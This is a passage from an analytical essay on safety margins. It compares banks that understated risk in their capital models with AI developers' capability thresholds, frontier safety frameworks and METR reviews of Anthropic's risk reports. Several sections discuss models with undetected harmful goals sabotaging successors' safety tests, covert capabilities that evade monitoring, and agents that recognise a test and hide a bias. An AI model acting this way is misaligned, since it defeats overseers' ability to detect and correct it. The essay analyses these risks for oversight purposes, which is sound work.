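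| Modelled weight, with a floor of 72.5% | 5.8 | 138 | 5.8% of loans |

The model lets the bank lend 2.5 times as much. A floor at 72.5% of the standard weight, which newer rules include in a looser form, would limit that to about 1.4 times. (The real floor applies to a bank's total, not to each loan.)

If the model is right, a 3.2% loss on loans to these borrowers is as unlikely as an 8% loss on loans to ordinary borrowers, so the bank is no more likely to fail than before. But if a kind of recession that the model left out causes a 4% loss, the bank fails with 250 of loans, though it would have survived with 100.

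### How German banks used their models

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that adopted the model-based rules made about half the loans. These banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank estimated the default risk of all its company loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement for only some of them.

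Some companies had a loan under the new rules at one of these banks and a loan still under the old rules at another. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default within a year, so their estimates should have matched on average. But the estimates were 22 to 29% lower for loans under the new rules, where they affected required capital, and this reduced that capital by roughly 12.5 to 17.5%. Interest rates on those loans were nevertheless similar or higher, which Behn and colleagues take as a sign that the banks knew the real risk.

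More borrowers defaulted than the banks had estimated. If the risk weights had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76% over what the rules required. About €24.4 billion of the shortfall came from the loans that the banks rated safest. The banks' estimates implied capital of 1.9% of those loans, while the actual defaults implied 6.1%. Under the formula, required capital rises fastest with the estimated default rate when borrowers are safe, so a slightly lower estimate reduces required capital most for those loans. The understatement was also greatest at banks with little capital to spare and disappeared at banks with capital ratios above 16.7%.

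The gap came mainly from new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. Few banks seem to have lowered the risk estimates on their old loans, which supervisors might have noticed.

Part of this could have happened without dishonesty. A bank tends to win business from the companies that its model rates too favourably, so it ends up with many borrowers whose risk it underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it leaves the buffer too small just as dishonesty would. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation, though the interest rates make them doubt that it was the whole cause.

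Lending at the 45 banks also grew about 9% more than at the others around the time of the reform. Within the 45, loans under the new rules grew about 8% more than loans still awaiting approval. The new weights averaged about 50%, compared with 62% for the other loans, so the same capital could have supported roughly 24% more lending. By this rough calculation, the banks used about a third of the extra room for company loans. They could have used the rest for other lending or dividends, or kept it as spare capital.

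The reform worked as intended in that lending grew most to companies with low estimated risk, but those were also the companies whose risk the banks understated most.

### Lower capital, lower estimates

When several banks share one large loan, each estimates the risk of the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 banks reported to US regulators for nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. The gap was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

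The pattern also held within each bank over time, so it does not just reflect some banks always being more relaxed about risk. It was stronger for privately owned companies, which outsiders know less about. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, which suggests that the estimates were less informative as well as too low.

Trading gives a faster test, because a bank learns every day whether it has lost more than its model predicted. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks reported a daily value at risk, an amount that losses should exceed on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. Losses exceeded this amount on an average of 0.09 days a quarter in 2002–2006, but 1.52 during the crisis in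 2007–2009, or about 2.4% of trading days. The average for the whole period was 0.54, slightly below the expected figure.

Turbulent markets explain only part of that rise. After controlling for conditions in each quarter and lasting differences between banks, Begley and colleagues found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital was associated with 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Greater risk-taking alone should not cause this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. The relationship was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reported figures were least reliable when a bank failure would have done the most harm.

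None of these studies can directly measure what bankers intended. A bank may have deliberately chosen a method that made its risk look lower, or just been slow to correct an error that saved it money. But Begley and colleagues found that when banks' capital was low, their reported risk responded less to recent market swings, as it would if banks were using their discretion over how to measure those swings.

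The crane's engineers gained nothing by understating their error, but these results add the problem that a scaled margin gives a bank a reason to do so. The bank's stated risk can therefore fall without any improvement in its forecasts.

### Better risk management before models set the rules

Banks have also used real gains in safety to take more risk. In a preliminary draft, *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Capital Budgeting in Financial Institutions*, Cebenoyan and Strahan (2000) used about 60,000 yearly observations of US banks from 1989 to 1993. They treated both buying and selling business loans as a sign of active risk management, because a bank with too many loans to one industry can sell some and buy loans to others.

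After adjusting for size and ownership, these banks' capital as a share of assets was 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than that of banks that did neither. Business loans, which are riskier than home loans, made up a share of their assets that was at least 3 points higher. Their return on equity was also about 3 points higher.

The next version of the paper, *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks* (2001), found that the active banks were safer than others with the same size, capital and lending. But these banks also held less capital and made riskier loans, so Cebenoyan and Strahan concluded that better risk management was likely to make credit more available without making banks safer, which would be full risk compensation.

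The evidence is weaker than the German study's because banks chose whether to trade loans and may have differed in other ways. The active banks' capital ratio was just 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than that of banks that only sold loans, so risk management may explain only a small part of the larger gap.

No regulator at that time let a bank's own credit model set its capital requirement, so a fixed rule does not necessarily prevent risk compensation. Many banks hold more capital than the minimum, and they can reduce the excess when they feel safer. They can also replace a loan with a riskier one that has the same risk weight.

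### Guards that rely less on the bank's estimate

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have added several limits on how far a bank's own models can lower its required capital. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights. The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* requires a bank's Tier 1 capital, the part that absorbs losses most reliably, to be at least 3% of its total exposures. Separate rules require Tier 1 capital to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets.

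Suppose a bank has 6 of Tier 1 capital and an average risk weight of 40%. The risk-weighted minimum would let it lend 250, but the leverage ratio limits it to 200. If we ignore the buffers above the minimum, the leverage ratio is the tighter limit whenever the average risk weight is below 50%. It requires the same capital for each unit of lending, whatever the bank believes about its borrowers. The Basel Committee calls it a "backstop", but it is thin, because a bank at the limit loses all its Tier 1 capital if it loses 3% of its exposures.

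The output floor sets a minimum for the modelled requirement, based on standard weights that regulators choose. A bank calculates its risk-weighted total with its own models and again with the standard methods. It then uses the larger of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standard one. In an example from the Basel Committee, the modelled total is 76 and the standard one is 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank needs about 8.1 of capital instead of 6.1.

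Once a bank reaches this floor, a lower risk estimate saves it no capital and so doesn't let it lend more, whether the estimate comes from an optimistic model or a better one. But because the floor applies to the total, individual loans can still have very little capital behind them. Suppose the standard weight is 100%, and the bank's model gives half its loans a weight of 40% and the other half 110%. The average is 75%, which is above the floor, so the bank keeps the full benefit of the 40% weight.

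The Basel Committee's timetable raises the floor in steps from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. Canada has had similar floors since it first let banks use internal models in 2008, according to the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, the country's bank regulator. Other countries have adopted the latest reforms unevenly, and US agencies proposed changing their capital rules in March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog.

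For trading, regulators have long used a test instead of a fixed limit. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts the days, out of the last 250, on which a bank lost more than its stated 99% value at risk. The bank multiplies its modelled requirement by 1.5 if there were up to four such days, by 1.7 if there were five, and by 2.0 if there were ten or more. The test is meant to keep breaches at 1% of days, but a bank's stated risk can still fall as long as its model passes.

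An accurate model should produce 2.5 breaches in 250 days, on average. If the days are independent, it has an 11% chance of producing five or more, which triggers a penalty. A model whose limit is breached twice as often as it should be has a 44% chance of avoiding the penalty.

The penalty may also be too small. Suppose a bank's true risk is 100, which requires 1.5 × 100 = 150 of capital. If it reports 70, it needs only 105 at first. If its losses are normally distributed, they will exceed the stated limit on about 5% of days, or 13 days in 250, and the multiplier will rise to 2.0. The bank then needs 140, which is still less than if it had reported honestly. The older multiplier, which ran from 3 to 4, also rose by at most a third.

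Supervisors can also withdraw permission to use the model, and a trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year loses that permission automatically. This is a more serious threat, but it only works if banks believe it will be carried out. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) gathered data on how banks revised their models and found that the actual penalties gave banks little reason to improve them and failed to deter misreporting.

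The newer trading rules set capital using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, instead of value at risk. If losses follow a normal curve, this makes almost no difference, since the new measure equals 2.34 standard deviations and the old one 2.33. The change matters when rare losses are much larger than a normal curve predicts.

The choice of data may matter more. According to the Basel Committee, a bank must use a record that goes back at least to 2007 and assume conditions like the 12 months in it that would be worst for its current holdings. A run of calm years therefore can't shrink the assumed losses, so the rule works like the floor under the crane's assumed error. However, the rule covers only the kinds of crisis in the record.

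If a bank has too little data to model a risk, it must use a stress scenario, and if its supervisor rejects the scenario, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly plans for the worst. The rules also allow only half the reduction in capital that a bank's model calculates by assuming that different markets won't all cause losses at once. If shares and currencies each need 10 of capital on their own, and the model calculates that they need 14 together, the bank must hold 17, halfway between 14 and the full 20.

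The last guard is the countercyclical buffer, which moves in the opposite direction to measured risk. Defaults are rare in a boom, so models tend to assign lower risk weights just as lending is growing fastest. A national authority that judges credit growth excessive can therefore require banks to hold a buffer of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. It gives banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase but can release the buffer at once in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending sharply.

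The countercyclical buffer comes on top of a permanent "conservation buffer" of 2.5%. In normal times, a bank with an average weight of 50% needs (8% + 2.5%) × 50 = 5.25 of capital for each 100 of loans. If a boom lowers the average weight to 40%, that drops to 4.2. Adding the full 2.5% countercyclical buffer raises it to 13% × 40 = 5.2. The buffer is meant to keep the capital behind lending steady through the cycle, but officials have to impose it while everything appears to be going well.

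A bank may use up its conservation buffer in bad times, but must then limit its dividends and bonuses. The Basel Committee says that banks should not run the buffer down in normal times to win market share. A bank that has used its buffer also may not justify generous dividends by predicting a recovery.

### The case for using the models

Fixed risk weights can encourage a bank to make riskier loans. Suppose a loan of 100 to a solid company earns the bank 0.5 a year after expected losses, while the same loan to a shaky company earns 1.2. If both loans have a weight of 100%, each needs 8 of capital. The returns on that capital are about 6% and 15%, so the bank prefers the shaky company. If the bank's model instead gives the loans weights of 40% and 150%, they need 3.2 and 12 of capital. The returns are then about 16% and 10%, so the bank prefers the solid company.

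Critics complained that Basel I let banks swap safe loans for riskier ones without needing more capital, and the newer safeguards partly bring that problem back. When the leverage ratio is what limits a bank's lending, the bank can make such swaps until its average risk weight reaches 50%. Beyond that point, the risk-weighted minimum becomes the limit. Regulators keep both rules because each restrains a kind of risk-taking that the other does not.

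Capital also has a cost. Behn and colleagues cite a study of British banks by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, which found that raising required capital by one percentage point reduced loan growth by 6.5 to 7.2 points, though they add that other studies usually find somewhat smaller effects. *Did Basel III Regulations Dampen Lending at Large Banks?*, published by the Mercatus Center, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that higher requirements put loans at a disadvantage to government bonds, which need no risk-based capital. Economists such as Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig reply that much of the cost is to banks rather than to society. Banks find borrowing cheap partly because interest is tax-deductible and creditors expect the state to rescue them.

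Stricter rules may also move the risk elsewhere. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2018) found in US supervisory records of shared business loans that banks with less capital kept smaller shares of the loans, while investment funds and other lightly regulated lenders took on more. In the 2008 crisis, loans that such lenders had financed with unstable funding were sold more and had larger price swings. The financial system as a whole therefore gains less safety than a rise in bank capital suggests.

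There is good evidence that banks' models contain useful information. In the German study, estimates for loans still under the old rules did not show the same downward bias. The models became less reliable where their results affected capital. This suggests that a bank can benefit from using a good model to choose borrowers even if the model has little influence on the size of the bank's buffer.

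Banks still have an incentive to understate risk when capital requirements are higher. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013), a theoretical paper, shows that raising requirements to allow for faulty models can increase risk if banks have little reason to use cautious ones. The higher requirement reduces lending, and scarcer credit encourages more banks to adopt optimistic models. A limit that does not depend on the model's output avoids part of this problem, because a bank gains nothing from a more optimistic model once the limit applies.

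### Where AI agents resemble banks

The comparison with banks holds best when an AI agent's own estimate of risk decides what it may do. If developers rewarded an agent for results during training but let it act only when its stated uncertainty was low, training would favour low stated uncertainty, even if nobody wanted that. A company that judges the danger of its own system before releasing it has much the same motive as a bank to understate risk.

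Bank supervisors have advantages that people overseeing AI mostly lack. They can measure risk in money, compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower, and check a trading model 250 times a year. Even so, banks understated their risks for years. Disasters caused by AI agents are too rare for regulators to check risk estimates against them in this way. Nobody has agreed on standard risk weights for an agent's actions either, so regulators can't set a floor as a percentage of a standard requirement, like the 72.5% floor for banks.

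In another way, AI agents should be easier to check than banks, because a developer can repeat a test on copies of the same agent, while a supervisor cannot run the same bank twice. The developer could give the copies the same task, telling some that a low risk estimate will earn them more freedom and others that it won't. Lower estimates from the first group would reveal the kind of bias found in the German loan records. The developer could run this test before using the agent, though an agent that recognised the test might still hide the bias.

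Capital also absorbs a loss after it happens, whether the cause was fraud, war or a faulty model. Few limits on AI can do this. A developer could set aside money in the same way for an agent that trades shares or writes software for a client. Money cannot undo deaths or the release of a dangerous pathogen, so for harms like these the margin has to come from limiting what the agent can do.

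## What margins do AI developers and operators keep today?

The largest AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add filters that block dangerous answers, guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely, or hold the model back.

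Developers try to trigger safeguards at a level of ability below the threshold, and the distance between the two levels is their safety margin. A developer that waits for a test to show that a model has reached the threshold may act too late, because developers test only now and then and a model can improve a good deal between tests. Testers may also fail to draw out everything the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. A better prompt, a set of tools or a little extra training can reveal abilities that the test missed, and people keep finding such improvements after a model's release.

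### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a numerical safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed Anthropic's own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Because tests can miss some of a model's abilities, the definition of level 3 included any ability that extra training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

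The company measured distance from the threshold in "effective compute", roughly the computing needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

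Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests are set to trigger at 100, a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model passes a test at 99 units and is next tested at 396, a fourfold interval. That test triggers while the model is still below 600. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests.

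The sixfold buffer leaves less room for under-elicitation than its size suggests. If better prompting would make the model perform as though it had twice the effective compute, the model at 396 units is already as capable as one at 792, which is past the danger point. With the worst timing, the buffer covers hidden ability equivalent to only about a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute.

A fixed ratio also gives developers less time when progress speeds up. A later version of the policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if progress doubled in speed. A model would cross a sixfold buffer in almost ten months at the slower rate and about five at the faster one, but engineers might need as long as before to build the safeguards.

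If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. If it found the model was close to the next level, it would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. But if the test had been too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, the company could write new tests and continue. Better knowledge of where the danger lay could therefore let it train more capable models with the same nominal buffer.

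### From a number to an argument

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" a developer needs. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

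| Version | Margin | When the company assesses its models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sixfold in effective compute | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| May 2025 | "Sufficiently below" the threshold | Every fourfold increase, or after six months of other improvements |
| July 2026 | No set size; the company publishes its reasoning about risk | In a report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |

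In place of the number, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods of enhancing models made surprising advances. Staff had to forecast informally how much test results would rise before the next round of testing because of further training and better elicitation. They also had to leave a margin in case someone stole the model and improved it in the months after testing. If the company couldn't make a convincing case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

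Anthropic applied this last rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons capable of mass casualties.

Placing the burden of proof on safety is a kind of pessimism, much like that of Bengio and colleagues' filter. It also works like a scaled margin. Better tests let a developer rule out danger closer to the threshold, so it can add safeguards later than it should with worse tests.

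Anthropic's reason for dropping the number is open to dispute. Doorn and Hansson defended fixed safety factors because engineers cannot put a meaningful probability on some dangers, while Anthropic treated similar uncertainty as a reason to remove the fixed factor. The company had a point, since six was a guess in a unit that researchers find hard to measure. But someone still has to guess how far below the threshold is "sufficiently" far. Under the 2025 policy, that decision fell to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. It is harder for outsiders to criticise their judgement as too lax, or to accuse the company of breaching it, than it would have been with a sixfold buffer.

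In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if its rivals do not. One threshold, on automating AI research, is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation.

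These are signs of a very large change, and a developer that waited for them would have little time left. The policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and that trigger milder safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. It also planned "early warning" tests that would leave a buffer before a model reached a critical level. Later versions specify an alert threshold, which a model passes when it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

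In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It had not reached the critical level, but Google thought a revised model might reach it within months and began work on safeguards sooner than planned.

The size of this margin depends on how often Google tests its models and how fast it expects them to improve. If Google foresees faster progress, the alert should come at a lower level of ability, whereas a fixed sixfold buffer would not adjust. But if Google underestimates the pace, the margin will be too small. More frequent tests also justify a smaller margin, so Google can use part of the safety gained from better monitoring to let models get closer to the critical level before the alert.

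OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two main capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. Automated tests first indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold, and experts then examine the model more closely.

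OpenAI's margin comes mostly from acting on incomplete evidence. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Both decisions brought safeguards forward, but outsiders can't infer from them how much doubt OpenAI would need to make the same choice again.

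### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models include a safety margin. The AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

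Under Measure 4.1 of that chapter, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account the limitations, changes and uncertainties of:

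- the sources of risk, for example because a model's abilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because testers may have under-elicited the model or because similar assessments have proved inaccurate;
- the safeguards, which somebody might circumvent, switch off or subvert.

The code sets no number for the margin or for the acceptable chance of disaster, but its list describes well what a margin has to cover. The second item requires developers to consider how accurate earlier assessments turned out to be, which directs them towards measured error. However, the Pacific fisheries managers also set a minimum value for that error, while the EU code lets each developer choose and justify its own margin.

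The European Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories send their safety frameworks and their reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

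This makes it hard for the public to judge how signatories apply the margin. Anthropic's policy took effect less than a month before enforcement began and contains no numerical margin for any of its thresholds. Separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy. The AI Office can compare the margins developers chose, but outside researchers mostly can't.

### Safety that comes from limited ability

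Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular reports on the overall risk from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of both reports published so far. In the first report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this rating.

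ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's second report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging its successor's safety tests. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Nobody had noticed the gap for eleven months, so the earlier risk rating had been too favourable, which is the kind of unmodelled error a margin is meant to absorb.

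METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

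The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions while the company checked their text.

The structure of Anthropic's case helps to explain METR's view. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating for misalignment with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' goals and the company's monitoring. The report considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but says that if it did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If models gained strong covert capabilities, the case would therefore depend heavily on the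 evidence about their goals, which METR found inadequate.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this kind of safety can disappear. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has undetected harmful goals, and a 1% chance that such a model could carry out serious sabotage without being caught. The combined risk is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and that 1% rises to 50%, the combined risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though the developer trains and monitors the model exactly as before. To bring the risk back down through alignment alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of undetected harmful goals from 5% to 0.1%, and have strong enough evidence to support that figure.

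A model's limited ability is therefore not a safety margin in the usual sense, because nobody deliberately maintains it. The developer is trying to make its models more capable, and each improvement removes some of the protection.

The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy allow the argument for ruling out sabotage to be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should rest increasingly on restricted access, monitoring and evidence about the models' tendencies. This order is reasonable if the later evidence is ready before the earlier argument fails. METR's review suggests that this evidence was not ready in mid-2026. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models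 grow.

Measuring the remaining distance also becomes harder as it shrinks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much wider access to company data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, so saturated tests are a reason for a larger margin.

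### How much freedom users give coding agents

Once a developer releases a model, users decide how much to let it do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. The share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically is one measure of how bold they are.

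Anthropic studied this in early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

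The two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may have replaced approving each action with interrupting when necessary. Whether this is as safe depends on the mistake. A user can interrupt a slow, misguided rewrite of a program but may not be quick enough to stop the agent deleting a database.

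Agents also worked for longer without stopping. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change came from a small number of ambitious uses. Turn length rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users weren't simply responding to each improvement in the model. The Decoder lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements as possible causes.

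These figures are consistent with risk compensation but do not establish it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, cautions that some users may be changing the default setting to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike working with an agent may also quit before their 750th session, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group. Most importantly, the study measured how much freedom users gave the agent, not how much harm resulted. Measuring compensation as Evans does for road safety would require the rate of damaging mistakes and an estimate of what that rate would have been if users had stayed as cautious as when they began.

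Heavier use can also offset a gain in safety per session. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic interprets the pattern differently, as a "deployment overhang" in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But a 50% success rate doesn't show that the model can safely work unsupervised. If half of the attempts at such tasks fail, users who keep checking have a sensible margin, at least where a failure is hard to undo. Anthropic also sells the agent and so benefits when people use it more freely.

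### More assertive self-driving cars

Early cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, often hesitated and gave way to almost everyone. In 2025 Waymo's managers told reporters that they had made the cars more "confidently assertive". They said that overly passive cars disrupted traffic and that the service could not have grown on San Francisco's busy streets without the change.

Waymo's safety record remained very good. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, up to January of that year, with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The company's figures up to June 2025, covering about 96 million miles, showed a 91% reduction. Serious crashes were so rare that the difference between the two percentages may be due to chance,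 but the figures don't suggest that the cars had become more dangerous.

However, a comparison with human drivers cannot show whether Waymo lost some of its safety gain by driving more assertively. Suppose better prediction alone would have led to 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but assertive driving cut that reduction to 91%. For every 100 serious crashes human drivers would have had, the cars would have 9 instead of 5. Risk compensation would have nearly doubled serious crashes, yet the cars would still look far safer than human drivers. The figures are also cumulative, so older miles, driven more cautiously, can hide a recent change.

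Assertive driving may prevent some crashes, because a car that brakes whenever it is unsure is hard for other drivers to predict and may be hit from behind. But Austin's school district reported about 20 cases in late 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in December to correct the fault. No one has shown that the more assertive style caused the violations.

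Waymo's case is therefore equally consistent with partial compensation and with no compensation. The company could find out which is right by running its newest prediction software in simulation on the same recorded traffic, once with the old, cautious driving style and once with the new, bolder one. The difference in simulated crashes would estimate how much the bolder style reduces or improves safety.

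## Why does competition wear margins down, and what keeps them in place?

Keeping a safety margin costs money every day, but it may prevent an accident only once in several decades, and much of that benefit goes to other people. Suppose a chemical company can save £1 million a year by running its plant closer to the limit, which raises the yearly chance of a £500 million accident from 0.1% to 0.5%. The extra expected harm is £2 million a year. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying £100 million, its own expected loss rises by only £0.4 million a year, so cutting the margin leaves it £0.6 million a year better off.

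Experience will probably seem to confirm the decision. Even at the higher risk, there is a 95% chance of ten years without an accident, so most managers would see only the savings. If a rival makes the same cut and lowers its prices, a company that keeps its margin also loses customers.

### Drift towards the edge

A margin can shrink without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

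Managers demand efficiency, which pushes work away from the first boundary, and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which pushes it away from the second. Both pressures move work towards the third. People constantly vary how they work, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort.

Several layers of protection can hide this drift. If one layer fails while the others still work, nothing visible happens, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. The safety of one person's shortcut then depends on the shortcuts other people are taking elsewhere. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, 193 people died. Rasmussen traces the disaster to separate decisions about passenger numbers, lorry loads, timetables, crew working patterns and the ship's transfer to a new port. Each decision made sense to the department that took it, but no department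 could see their combined effect.

Rasmussen relied largely on inquiries into disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such inquiries do not cover organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves, so his account explains how margins can wear away but not how often they do.

Rasmussen doubted that simply widening the margin was a reliable remedy, because people would probably adapt to it, as in risk compensation. He thought it better to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it. This can also make work more efficient, since people can work with a smaller margin when they know the boundary. But someone has to know where the boundary is, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not.

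### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

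A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose if each did the best it could given the others' choices. With e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
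|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
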